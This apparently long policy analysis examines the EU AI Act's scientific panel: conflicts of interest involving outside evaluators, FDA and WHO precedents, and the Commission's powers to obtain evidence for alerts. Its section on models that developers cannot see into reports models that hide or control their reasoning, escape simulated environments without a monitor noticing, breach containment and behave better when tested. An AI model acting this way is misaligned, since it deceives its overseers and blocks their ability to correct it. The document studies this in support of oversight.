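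On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI. They will look for models trying to undermine their own alignment, or their successors', during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Transluce and Goodfire as having similar arrangements. A month earlier, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", a term from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Hobbhahn, a panel member, runs Apollo Research, and another member, Hjalmar Wijk, has worked at METR.

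These agreements do not show that any member has broken a rule, because they are between organisations and neither the regulation nor the call forbids a member's employer from contracting with a provider. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June, months before the announcements, but the relationships are older. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on methods for preventing models from scheming, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and for anyone employed by one of these evaluators, a team inside OpenAI or Anthropic is surely a change worth declaring. Evaluators who personally sign a confidentiality agreement with the company may also have a contract of their own, which would bring them closer to what the ban covers.

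Evaluators' need for a company's cooperation is probably a bigger difficulty than money. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that met those conditions would still need the company's permission to do its most interesting work. If Hobbhahn drafted an alert about an OpenAI model, OpenAI might decline to extend the pilot. If he argued against an alert, critics could say he was protecting the pilot. An organisation that exists to find dangerous behaviour in models also has a professional stake in finding some, which gives it a reason to favour alerts.

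METR has been willing to disagree with its host. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement is decent evidence of independence, although contradicting a company about a threshold does it much less harm than alerting its regulator would.

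Confidentiality may be the bigger problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose the removal. An evaluator who had seen the full evidence and also sat on the EU panel might know exactly what an alert should include but be unable to disclose it. The other members would then have to decide how much weight to give a colleague's judgment when they could not examine the reasons for it.

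One could require such members to stand aside from anything that concerns a company their employer works with. That rule would be simple, but for an alert about OpenAI it would remove some of the few outsiders who have watched OpenAI's models in training. A better arrangement would let them attend, answer questions and point out technical mistakes, but not draft or vote. The European Commission's existing remedies allow this, but it is not known whether the Commission has used them. Its account of the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic does not name the members who contributed them or mention any recusals.

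The AI Office will soon have to judge some of these organisations anyway. It is developing a scoring system for the outside evaluators that companies use to meet their duties under the Act, and it discussed the criteria with 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scores are not meant for panel members, but it would be odd for the office to rate an evaluator as too close to a company and then let the evaluator's staff draft an alert about that company's model.

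### What FDA votes show about financial ties

Nobody can yet check whether ties of this kind affect the EU panel's votes, because there have been no alerts to study. The FDA has decades of recorded votes, along with disclosures of members' financial interests.

US law is stricter than the EU rules in one respect. Members of FDA advisory committees usually count as special government employees, and a criminal statute bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. A grant to a professor's university can therefore create a conflict even if the professor gets none of the money. The FDA can waive the ban if it decides that the need for the person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict.

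For years, the US Food and Drug Administration freely allowed members with conflicts of interest to take part in its drug advisory committees. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined the records of 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members were absent because of a recusal. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to how people voted. Excluding the conflicted voters made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings but did not change the majority at any of them.

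That last finding is reassuring, but it has a well-known exception just outside the study's dates. In February 2005, an FDA committee of 32 voted on painkillers that seemed to raise the risk of heart attacks. The New York Times article *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties* (Harris and Berenson, 2005) reported that ten of the members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Nine of the ten voted to let Bextra stay on the market, and nine voted to let Vioxx return to it. The committee supported Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. Without the ten, it would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Ties that make little difference in most votes can therefore decide a close one, which is when a regulator most needs advice it can trust.

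*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter grouped members by whom they had financial ties to, then used a statistical model to compare each group with members who had none.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with members without ties | Chance of a favourable vote, if it would otherwise be 50% |
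|---|---|---|
| Only to the company whose product was under review | 1.49 times as high | 60% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance | 54% |
| Advisory board seat, only for that company | 4.97 times as high | 83% |

The last column simply converts the odds into probabilities. A member who worked for one company tended to favour it, and one who sat on its advisory board favoured it strongly. Members who worked for several companies behaved much like members who worked for none.

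These findings have several possible explanations. Someone with many clients may not need to please any one of them, or companies may all want to hire the same respected specialists, who would have been even-handed anyway. A doctor may join a company's advisory board because they already believe in its drug. The study compared existing members and did not assign ties to them, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The findings are still a reason to worry less about an evaluator who works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than about one who depends on OpenAI alone. They are a weaker guide to ties based on access rather than payment, which nobody has studied in the same way.

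Congress changed the rules during the period that Pham-Kanter studied. A 2007 law required the FDA to reduce its rate of waivers by a quarter over five years and to publish each waiver, with its reasons, before the meeting. After complaints that the agency was struggling to find qualified members, a 2012 law removed the limit but kept the publication requirement. The EU panel has no equivalent rules. If the Commission's reviewers let an expert with a substantial tie vote, they do not have to explain the decision in public.

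Neither system does much about rewards that members receive after they vote. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the journal Science, examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it approved between 2008 and 2014. Over about four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and 26 received more than $100,000. The doctors could not have declared this money before they voted. The payments do not prove that anyone voted in the hope of being paid, because companies naturally hire prominent specialists.

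The EU bars panel members from working for a provider only until their term ends, which for the current panel is in mid-2028. Members must report upcoming activities, which should include a job they have already accepted, but the panel's regulation sets no cooling-off period, so they can join an AI company the day after they leave. Because the leading companies pay far more than universities, the prospect of such a job may tempt members more than any existing grant. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors, by contrast, include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

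### Secrecy at the WHO and donors at the UN

The WHO learned in 2009 how much damage undeclared interests can do even if they influence nothing. When a new H1N1 influenza strain, known as swine flu, began to spread in April, the Director-General convened an Emergency Committee and, on its advice, declared an international health emergency. In June, after consulting the committee again, she declared a pandemic. That declaration was worth a great deal of money because it brought into force vaccine contracts that several governments had signed. The WHO named the committee's chair but kept the other members' names secret to protect them from pressure.

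The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and governments had large stocks of unused vaccine. In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, published Cohen and Carter's investigation, *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"*. It reported that three scientists who had helped prepare the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had previously taken money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made such products. The scientists had disclosed these ties in other publications, but the WHO's guidance did not mention them. Outsiders also could not check whether members of the Emergency Committee had similar ties, because they did not know who the members were. The WHO published the names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

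In 2011, an independent review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it found that the WHO lacked adequate procedures for disclosing and managing its experts' conflicts of interest. The reviewers thought keeping members' names secret was understandable for an advisory committee that meets once, but unsuitable for one that gives advice for months. By then, suspicion of commercial influence had been circulating for about a year, and the WHO had been defending its experts throughout that time while refusing to name them.

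The EU panel has avoided that mistake because the Commission publishes members' names and declarations. The United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been less careful. Its 40 members write reports on AI's capabilities and risks but cannot send alerts to a regulator. Governments left the panel's rules vague when they created it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, the intergovernmental panels on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts.

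The UN panel's preliminary report, published in the summer of 2026, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report gave no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests, but said this was not evidence of capture. They wanted full declarations for every member, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules on recusal. It is difficult to find anyone in this field with no connections, and their own article needed two disclosures: Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network.

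The dispute intensified on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose technology the panel had assessed. The title indicates that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts". Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that donors shaped the report, but the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published the ties itself in July.

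The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair. He is also a member of the EU panel, which publishes his declaration of interests, as EU law requires.

### When a conflict can overturn a decision

In the cases so far, a badly handled conflict somewhat damaged an institution's reputation. In the EU, it can also lead a court to annul a Commission decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did so on 14 March 2024 in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (case C-291/22 P). A French company had applied for approval to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the Commission, consulted a group of experts convened for the case, one of whom was a principal investigator for a rival medicine. The agency's policy on competing interests allowed the expert to take part. The agency's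 committee advised against approval, and the Commission refused it in 2020.

The Court annulled the refusal. EU law requires authorities to be impartial in two senses. Subjective impartiality means nobody involved shows actual bias or prejudice. Objective impartiality means the authority offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A company that relies on objective impartiality has to point to a reasonable doubt that the authority cannot dispel, but does not have to prove that an expert was biased.

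The Court rejected the agency's argument that the doubt was dispelled because the experts had reached their view together. It reasoned that each member of such a group can considerably influence its confidential discussions, and that the group's opinion can decisively influence what follows. Complying with the agency's own conflict policy was not enough either, because the policy did not guarantee impartiality. The expert's tie was only part of the reason for the annulment, because the Court also faulted the agency for not consulting its standing group on psychiatry.

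An alert from the EU panel is a warning, so a company would be more likely to challenge what the Commission did next, such as designating its model as a systemic risk. The Commission would have a better defence than it had over Hopveus, because at least 31 people must support an alert and the AI Office has to evaluate it before acting. The Commission can also designate a model without an alert, so it could argue that the decision rested on its own assessment. That argument will be convincing only if there was a real assessment. If a small office with little time copied the panel's technical findings into its decision, the company could say that the rapporteur had in effect made the decision.

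The expert in the Hopveus case had a tie to a competitor, and such ties could be a serious problem in AI. If the Commission designated a Google model after an alert drafted by someone whose employer works inside OpenAI, Google would only need to show that a reasonable observer might wonder whether the drafter wanted to help OpenAI, not that the drafter actually did. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that ties to several companies do little to distort an expert's votes, but in court each additional tie gives another company something to complain about. An evaluator that works with every leading company might therefore have a fairly low risk of bias but still be open to legal challenge.

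The courts are also likely to catch bias only when it leads to an alert. A company has a strong reason to challenge an alert that a rival's friends helped to write. But if a company's own friends on the panel talked their colleagues out of an alert, there would be no decision to annul and probably nobody with the right to sue. Public declarations of interests and a record of recusals are the main protection against that.

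### Excluding conflicted experts or balancing them

Six months after the Hopveus ruling, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wrote to the Commission about the future panel. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They thought conflicts of interest could not be managed in these conditions and quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Citing the ruling, they warned that companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. Experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

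The letter is right about the legal danger, but "will be successfully challenged" is too confident, because a tie held by one voter among 60 is weaker grounds for a challenge than a tie held by whoever wrote the alert. Its optimism about recruitment is harder to accept. Shrishak and Ryan quote a US antitrust official's remark that a truly neutral academic expert is increasingly rare, then tell the Commission that it "will not find it difficult" to assemble an excellent and impartial panel. Both could be true if the EU pays for enough good research to keep 60 suitable people free of industry money, but that funding would not give them access to unreleased models.

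Zenner starts from the same shortage but reaches the opposite conclusion. He would accept members with industry grants or contracts for testing models, as long as enough others have no such ties and the panel "is impartial as a group". This is sensible for the final vote, because 31 members have to agree and one member with a tie can rarely decide the result, although ten might, as in the painkiller votes of 2005. It is much less convincing for the drafting, because a rapporteur and two contributors choose the evidence, describe the risk and decide what to leave out, and most of the people who vote on their text will not have tested the model themselves. The Court's ruling also makes it risky to rely on other members to offset one member's tie.

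The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which each of the UN panel's working groups could include up to three experts with ties to industry, and companies would have a separate advisory council. A numerical limit is easy to check and does not require anyone to judge how compromised a particular person is. The limit would need adjusting for the EU panel, whose drafting team usually has three people. A sensible version would require a rapporteur with no significant tie to the company concerned or its direct competitors, and allow at most one contributor with such a tie.

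## Getting evidence from the companies and states being watched

A panel judging a danger usually needs information from whoever has the most to lose from a warning. An AI company has the full results of its tests, records of what its models did during them, and customer complaints. A government has the hospital reports and laboratory samples from an outbreak on its territory. Either can mislead a panel without lying, by replying slowly, answering only the exact question, or avoiding looking for something it would rather not find. Either may also have honest reasons for withholding information, such as trade secrets or patients' privacy.

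Governments have agreed by treaty to report outbreaks to the WHO, but the WHO cannot punish those that fail to do so. AI companies must answer requests for information from the European Commission, but the EU's scientific panel can only ask the Commission to make such a request.

### How the EU panel asks for documents

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission send a provider a formal request for information after "a duly substantiated request from the scientific panel". The provider must reply by a deadline the Commission sets. The AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

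Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation set out the steps:

1. A rapporteur appointed for one of the panel's tasks drafts the request, stating its purpose and naming the contributors.
2. At least a third of the members, which means 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the request goes no further than the task needs.
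4. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. It has two weeks from the day the request is complete, and if it asks the rapporteur for more detail, the request does not count as complete until the answer arrives.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request to the company. If it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons.
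6. Before seeing anything, the rapporteur promises to use the material only for the stated purpose and describes how they will protect it. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.
7. The rapporteur and contributors read the material through a secure system for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend.

Twenty supporters is a high threshold for a request for information. The panel needs only eleven more to issue an alert, so a rapporteur with 20 colleagues behind a request may decide to try persuading those eleven instead. The regulation lets the panel's rules of procedure include a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. This could make the threshold easier to reach, but on a cautious legal reading, silence may not be enough to "authorise" a request.

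The necessity test is hard to pass because an alert needs only "reason to suspect" a risk. The AI Office could tell a rapporteur that the documents would be useful but that the panel can do its job without them. A rapporteur who already had enough evidence to prove the need for more would often have enough for an alert. The proportionality test is also hard to pass, because it is difficult to specify the "amount, scope, granularity and type" of records that nobody outside the company has seen. Article 91 lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. The AI Office could use this dialogue to find out what records exist, but the article does not mention the panel as a participant.

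The AI Office might not act on a request even if it passes both tests. The Commission wrote in the regulation's preamble that the AI Office "should" prepare a request for information once it decides to honour the panel's request, but wrote only "may" in the operative text. The AI Office must regularly report the panel's requests, and its decisions on them, to the AI Board, so national governments would learn of a refusal, though the public might not.

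The two-week limit covers only part of the wait. The rapporteur has to collect the authorisations beforehand, and afterwards the Commission has to adopt and send the request and the company has to answer. The regulation sets no maximum for any of these steps. Even a smooth request could easily take two or three months, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

The limits on access are easier to defend. Documents about a model's weaknesses could help someone attack it, and the 60 members use computer systems that vary widely in security. Companies are also likely to hand over more if they expect three readers rather than 60. The drawback is that up to 57 members have to vote on an alert without having read the documents behind it.

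### Members who start an alert themselves

Members can start an alert on their own initiative, but under Article 15(2) only an appointed rapporteur can request information. Unless somebody appoints a rapporteur for their alert, the members most worried about a model might have no way to ask for documents about it.

The rules, read carefully, partly fill this gap. Article 68(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists alerting the AI Office as one of the panel's tasks, and under Article 7(2) the Commission may appoint a rapporteur for each listed task. Nothing limits this to tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who have begun an alert can therefore ask for one of them to be appointed rapporteur, who can then request information like any other rapporteur.

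But the Commission does not have to agree, and the regulation sets no deadline for its answer. The regulation is also inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Under Article 7(2), the Commission does so in consultation with the chair, but Article 15(2) refers to a rapporteur "appointed by the Secretariat", and the preamble mentions the chair and the secretariat together. This probably makes little difference in practice, because Commission staff run the secretariat and the panel cannot appoint a rapporteur without them under any of these versions.

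The members would have a decent legal argument if the Commission refused to appoint a rapporteur. Article 91 refers to a request from "the scientific panel", and only the Commission's own implementing regulation mentions rapporteurs. An implementing regulation is supposed to give effect to the law above it, so the Commission should not be able to block a power in the Act by declining to fill a post that its own regulation created. Article 91 does contain a drafting error, which the amendments of July 2026 did not correct. It describes the panel's tasks as those "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph lists the members' qualifications, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). A company's lawyers might mention the error, but a court would almost certainly read the article as referring to the tasks.

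The panel's rules of procedure could close most of the remaining gap. A sensible rule would have the secretariat propose a rapporteur within a week of hearing from, say, five members that they are preparing an alert, and choose the rapporteur from among them. The secretariat would have to agree to this rule, and the Commission would keep its discretion under the regulation, but officials who had agreed to the rule would find it awkward to ignore.

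It is unclear whether the panel has rules of procedure yet. The European Commission must publish them, but its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention any. The separate Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to Uuk.

Members can also avoid the formal route by suggesting questions for the AI Office to ask in its own name, as they did for its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This requires neither a rapporteur nor 20 signatures. But it works only when the AI Office already wants to ask, and the regulation does not entitle those members to read the answers, because its access rules cover only material that the Commission obtained at the panel's request.

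### Evidence that does not need a formal request

Under the European Commission's Article 90, an alert can also include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative.

| Source | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | The company's tests, the risks it considered and its reasons for release | Raw results and anything the company regards as secret |
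| Serious-incident reports | Harm that has already happened, and its likely cause | Near misses, and dangers that nobody has yet met in practice |
| Outside evaluations | Results from testers who do not work for the company | Anything beyond the access the company allowed |
| Whistleblower reports | Ignored warnings, hidden results and disagreements among staff | The rest of the picture, since one employee may know only part of it |
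| Panel hearings | What companies, researchers and affected people will tell a regulator openly | Confidential material |
| Members' own tests | How the product behaves for an ordinary customer | Unreleased models, and abilities that the safeguards hide |

The AI Office gets better safety and incident reports than the public does. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice send it a detailed safety report on each of their most advanced models, and publish at most a summary. They also promise to report serious incidents within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), and ten days for a death. The panel has no automatic right to see either kind of report, though it would be an obvious body to check them for early signs of danger. The AI Office could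 share them by asking the panel for advice on a batch of reports, which would let it appoint a rapporteur.

The whistleblower channel also goes to the AI Office, which opened it in November 2025. Employees of AI companies can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. That protection may not extend to an employee who approaches a panel member privately, since a member serving in a personal capacity is not obviously a competent authority. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California. A 2025 state law there protects certain AI company employees who report dangers internally or to state and federal authorities, but it does not mention reports to EU authorities.

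Hearings are easier to arrange than document requests, because only three members need to ask the chair for one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings suit cyber defenders who can describe what they have noticed since a model's release, but not engineers who are afraid of being identified.

Members can start their own tests the same day they become worried. This is the only source in the table that requires no cooperation beyond an ordinary customer account, though the company can close the account if the tests break its terms of use. A dangerous result is strong evidence because any other customer could get it too, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The tester may have tried too little, the safeguards may have blocked a request that the underlying model could fulfil, or the model may have detected the test and behaved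 better than usual. Companies also often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A panel member with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from such a model, read its reasoning in full and repeat an experiment a thousand times without the developer knowing. The panel may therefore find it easier to write a well-supported alert about an open model than about a more dangerous closed one.

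### Models that stay inside the company

Almost none of these sources works for a model that a company uses only internally. The model has no customers who might complain about it, and panel members can't test it because the public has no access. The company may not have written a safety report, because the code of practice ties that report to putting the model on the market. Outsiders may learn of the model only from an employee or from an evaluator whom the company has given access.

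This matters more because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A company might use its strongest model to write code and run experiments for months before selling it, and give it access to internal computers that customers' copies would not have. The model could escape or commit sabotage during that period.

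The AI Act gives little help with unreleased models. Its definition leaves out models still in research and development, and its preamble also sets aside models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot might well be essential to a product, but the company could dispute this for a long time. A provider that intends to sell a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations, so the AI Office may know that a large model is coming, but it would learn little from the notification about what the model can do.

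The best way to learn about an internal model is probably through questions about a related model that is already on sale. A provider has to assess the risks of the models it sells, and an accident with a closely related internal model is relevant to that assessment. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about "all instances in which models breached containment", which suggests that it takes a broad view of its powers here.

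### What governments have to tell the WHO

The WHO has a similar problem with governments, which can lose billions in trade and tourism when they report an outbreak. The International Health Regulations are meant to limit governments' discretion over what to report. Under Article 6, a government must assess a worrying event by answering four questions: whether its effect on health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, it must notify without going through the questions. The 24 hours begin only when the government has made its assessment, so slow officials can delay a notification without breaking the rule.

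Articles 7 and 8 cover information about other unexpected events and voluntary consultation when a government is unsure. Articles 9 and 10 cover what happens when a government keeps quiet. Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from other sources, including journalists, doctors and foreign governments, but it must try to verify them with the country concerned before acting. Article 10 requires that country to give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the country then turns down the WHO's offer of help, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough. The WHO cannot fine the country, and it needs the country's permission to send in investigators.

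The COVID-19 pandemic tested these rules severely. The WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia cases with no known cause, and its system for scanning open sources picked up a report of the same cases from ProMED, a disease-alert service. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020. China took about twice as long to reply as the treaty allows, reporting 44 cases on 3 January.

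Over the next two weeks, the WHO publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained in private that they were getting too little data, according to a June 2020 Associated Press investigation based partly on recordings of internal meetings. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the authorities released it, which they did only after another laboratory in China published it on 11 January. WHO officials were afraid they would lose the access they had if they criticized China. The AI Office could easily end up in the same position with a company that shares more than the law requires.

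The WHO's Emergency Committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 January 2020, when China had reported 557 confirmed cases. The members disagreed that day and the next about whether the outbreak was an international health emergency, and the Director-General did not declare one. When the committee reconvened on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them. The virus had also spread from person to person in three countries outside China. The members were now almost unanimous, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. Some of the new evidence had come from governments other than China's, so the committee depended less on one country's account.

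In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry requested by the WHO's member states, published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*. The panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, so the eight-day delay is hard to blame on missing evidence alone. The committee had enough evidence to justify a declaration, but some members wanted more. The panel also considered the treaty's notification and verification procedures too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. Governments amended the treaty in 2024 but did not give the WHO a power of inspection.

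An earlier declaration might not have saved many lives, since the same inquiry found that most countries did too little in February even after the declaration. Still, the EU panel could copy two of the WHO's practices without new legislation. It could routinely scan public sources, which is how the WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, and it could use evidence from third parties. The treaty requires governments to tell the WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a health risk outside their territory that could spread internationally, for instance because a sick traveller has arrived. The AI Act does not similarly require a business harmed by someone else's general-purpose model to tell the AI Office, but the panel could invite such reports and hold hearings on them.

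### How the FDA checks a company's data

Drug companies must give the FDA data on individual patients as well as their own analysis. Since the end of 2016, the agency has required most new trials to use a standard electronic format, so its statisticians can rerun the analysis fairly quickly and see whether the result changes under different assumptions, for example about patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals where the trial took place and compare the original medical records with what the company submitted. The advisory committee receives separate briefing papers from the company and FDA staff before it meets.

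A trial of the painkiller Celebrex shows why reviewers need a company's full data. In September 2000, the medical journal JAMA published a study of about 8,000 arthritis patients in which Celebrex seemed to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older drugs. Michael Wolfe, a specialist in digestive diseases, co-wrote a favourable editorial. In February 2001 he sat on the FDA advisory committee that reviewed the study, where he learned from data the company had to give the regulator that the article covered only the first six months of a trial that ran for more than a year. Over the whole period, most of the advantage had disappeared, and Wolfe changed his view (Susan Okie, *Missing Data on Celebrex*, Washington Post, 2001).

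Reanalysis can also go wrong. In 2010, an FDA reviewer examined patient files from a large trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and found apparent heart problems that the investigators had not counted. The trial had been the main evidence that the drug was safe for the heart, and the FDA sharply restricted the drug's use that September. A Duke University team later reclassified the trial's deaths, heart attacks and strokes independently and got results close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. A regulator's reanalysis of company data therefore needs independent review too.

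For AI, the closest thing to patient data is the complete record of an evaluation, including every prompt, every tool the model could use, every output and every failed run. The EU's code of practice asks companies to give the AI Office a small part of that record, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office requests them. Five samples might show that a test was badly designed, but they are too few to recalculate a success rate. Companies would also need to file their plans before testing, as drug companies do for clinical trials, so that they could not run ten versions of a test and report only the most reassuring result.

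An AI evaluator can rerun a company's whole experiment if they have the same version of the model. This gives AI regulators a large advantage over the FDA, which cannot give the same patients the drug again. The evaluator would need the model with its safeguards both on and off. They would also need to know how hard the company had tried to bring out the dangerous ability, since almost any model can look safe if the testers make little effort. The European Commission's *Article 92* already allows some of this. The AI Office can evaluate a model, request access through an API (the interface other programs use to reach a model) or to the source code, and appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

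However, Article 92 applies late in the process. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board. It can then evaluate a model only to check compliance with the Act when the company's answers are not enough, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert. The best evidence may therefore become available only after the panel has voted. The FDA does its checking before its committee meets because the company is waiting for permission to sell, whereas an AI company that already has customers does not have that reason to cooperate.

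Money and time are further obstacles. A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, and a standard review takes about ten months. The AI Office has only a small evaluation unit, and ten months is a long time in the life of an AI model. In a realistic European version, the office would probably recheck only the few tests on which a company's safety case depends, using records the company prepared in a standard format during testing. It could then give the panel its own short analysis alongside the company's, as FDA staff do for their committees.

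### When the developer does not know either

All of these methods assume that the company has the evidence, or could find it if it looked. That is becoming less certain. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A common way to monitor an AI model is to have a second model read its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The reasoning text is useful because it may include a plan to get round a restriction before the model tries to do so.

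On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its testing of advanced models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that models can now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning text contains when a tester asks them to. In experiments where testers told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, newer models more often went undetected by a monitor that could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

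The testers in those experiments had asked for the bad behaviour, so the results provide little evidence of how often models would hide something unprompted. But they do make a company's reassurances harder to interpret. Suppose the Commission asks a provider whether its model has ever tried to disable the company's security controls, and the provider answers truthfully that its monitors have found no such case. That answer is quite informative if the monitors catch nine attempts in ten, but close to worthless if they catch two in ten. The panel would need to know the monitors' detection rate, which the company may never have measured.

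Public health has long had the same difficulty with countries that lack laboratories, which may report no cases only because they have not tested for them. Article 5 of the International Health Regulations therefore requires every government to build the capacity to detect outbreaks as well as report them. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and track serious incidents, but sets no minimum for how much misbehaviour their monitors must catch. A rapporteur could begin to fill that gap with an ordinary request for information. The request would ask the company to plant known examples of misbehaviour among its records, if it has not already done so, and report how many its monitors found.

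## Deciding whether the evidence justifies an alert

The EU panel will seldom have all the evidence it would like, so its members need to know how much is enough. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the panel may send an alert where it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
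- that the model meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines the systemic-risk class

Either ground is sufficient for an alert, but the word "may" lets the panel decide against one, for instance because the AI Office is already investigating the same model.

### What counts as "reason to suspect"

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. Members can meet it without thinking that a model is probably dangerous, but they need some fact to support their suspicion. For example, a scientist who puts the chance of serious danger at one in ten has a reason to suspect if they can point to a test result that explains why the chance isn't one in a thousand.

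The Act sets a higher standard for stronger action than an alert. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In competition cases, the EU courts have required the Commission to have reasonably serious indications of wrongdoing before it inspects a company's offices. An alert does not itself send inspectors to a company, so a court would probably require less evidence for one.

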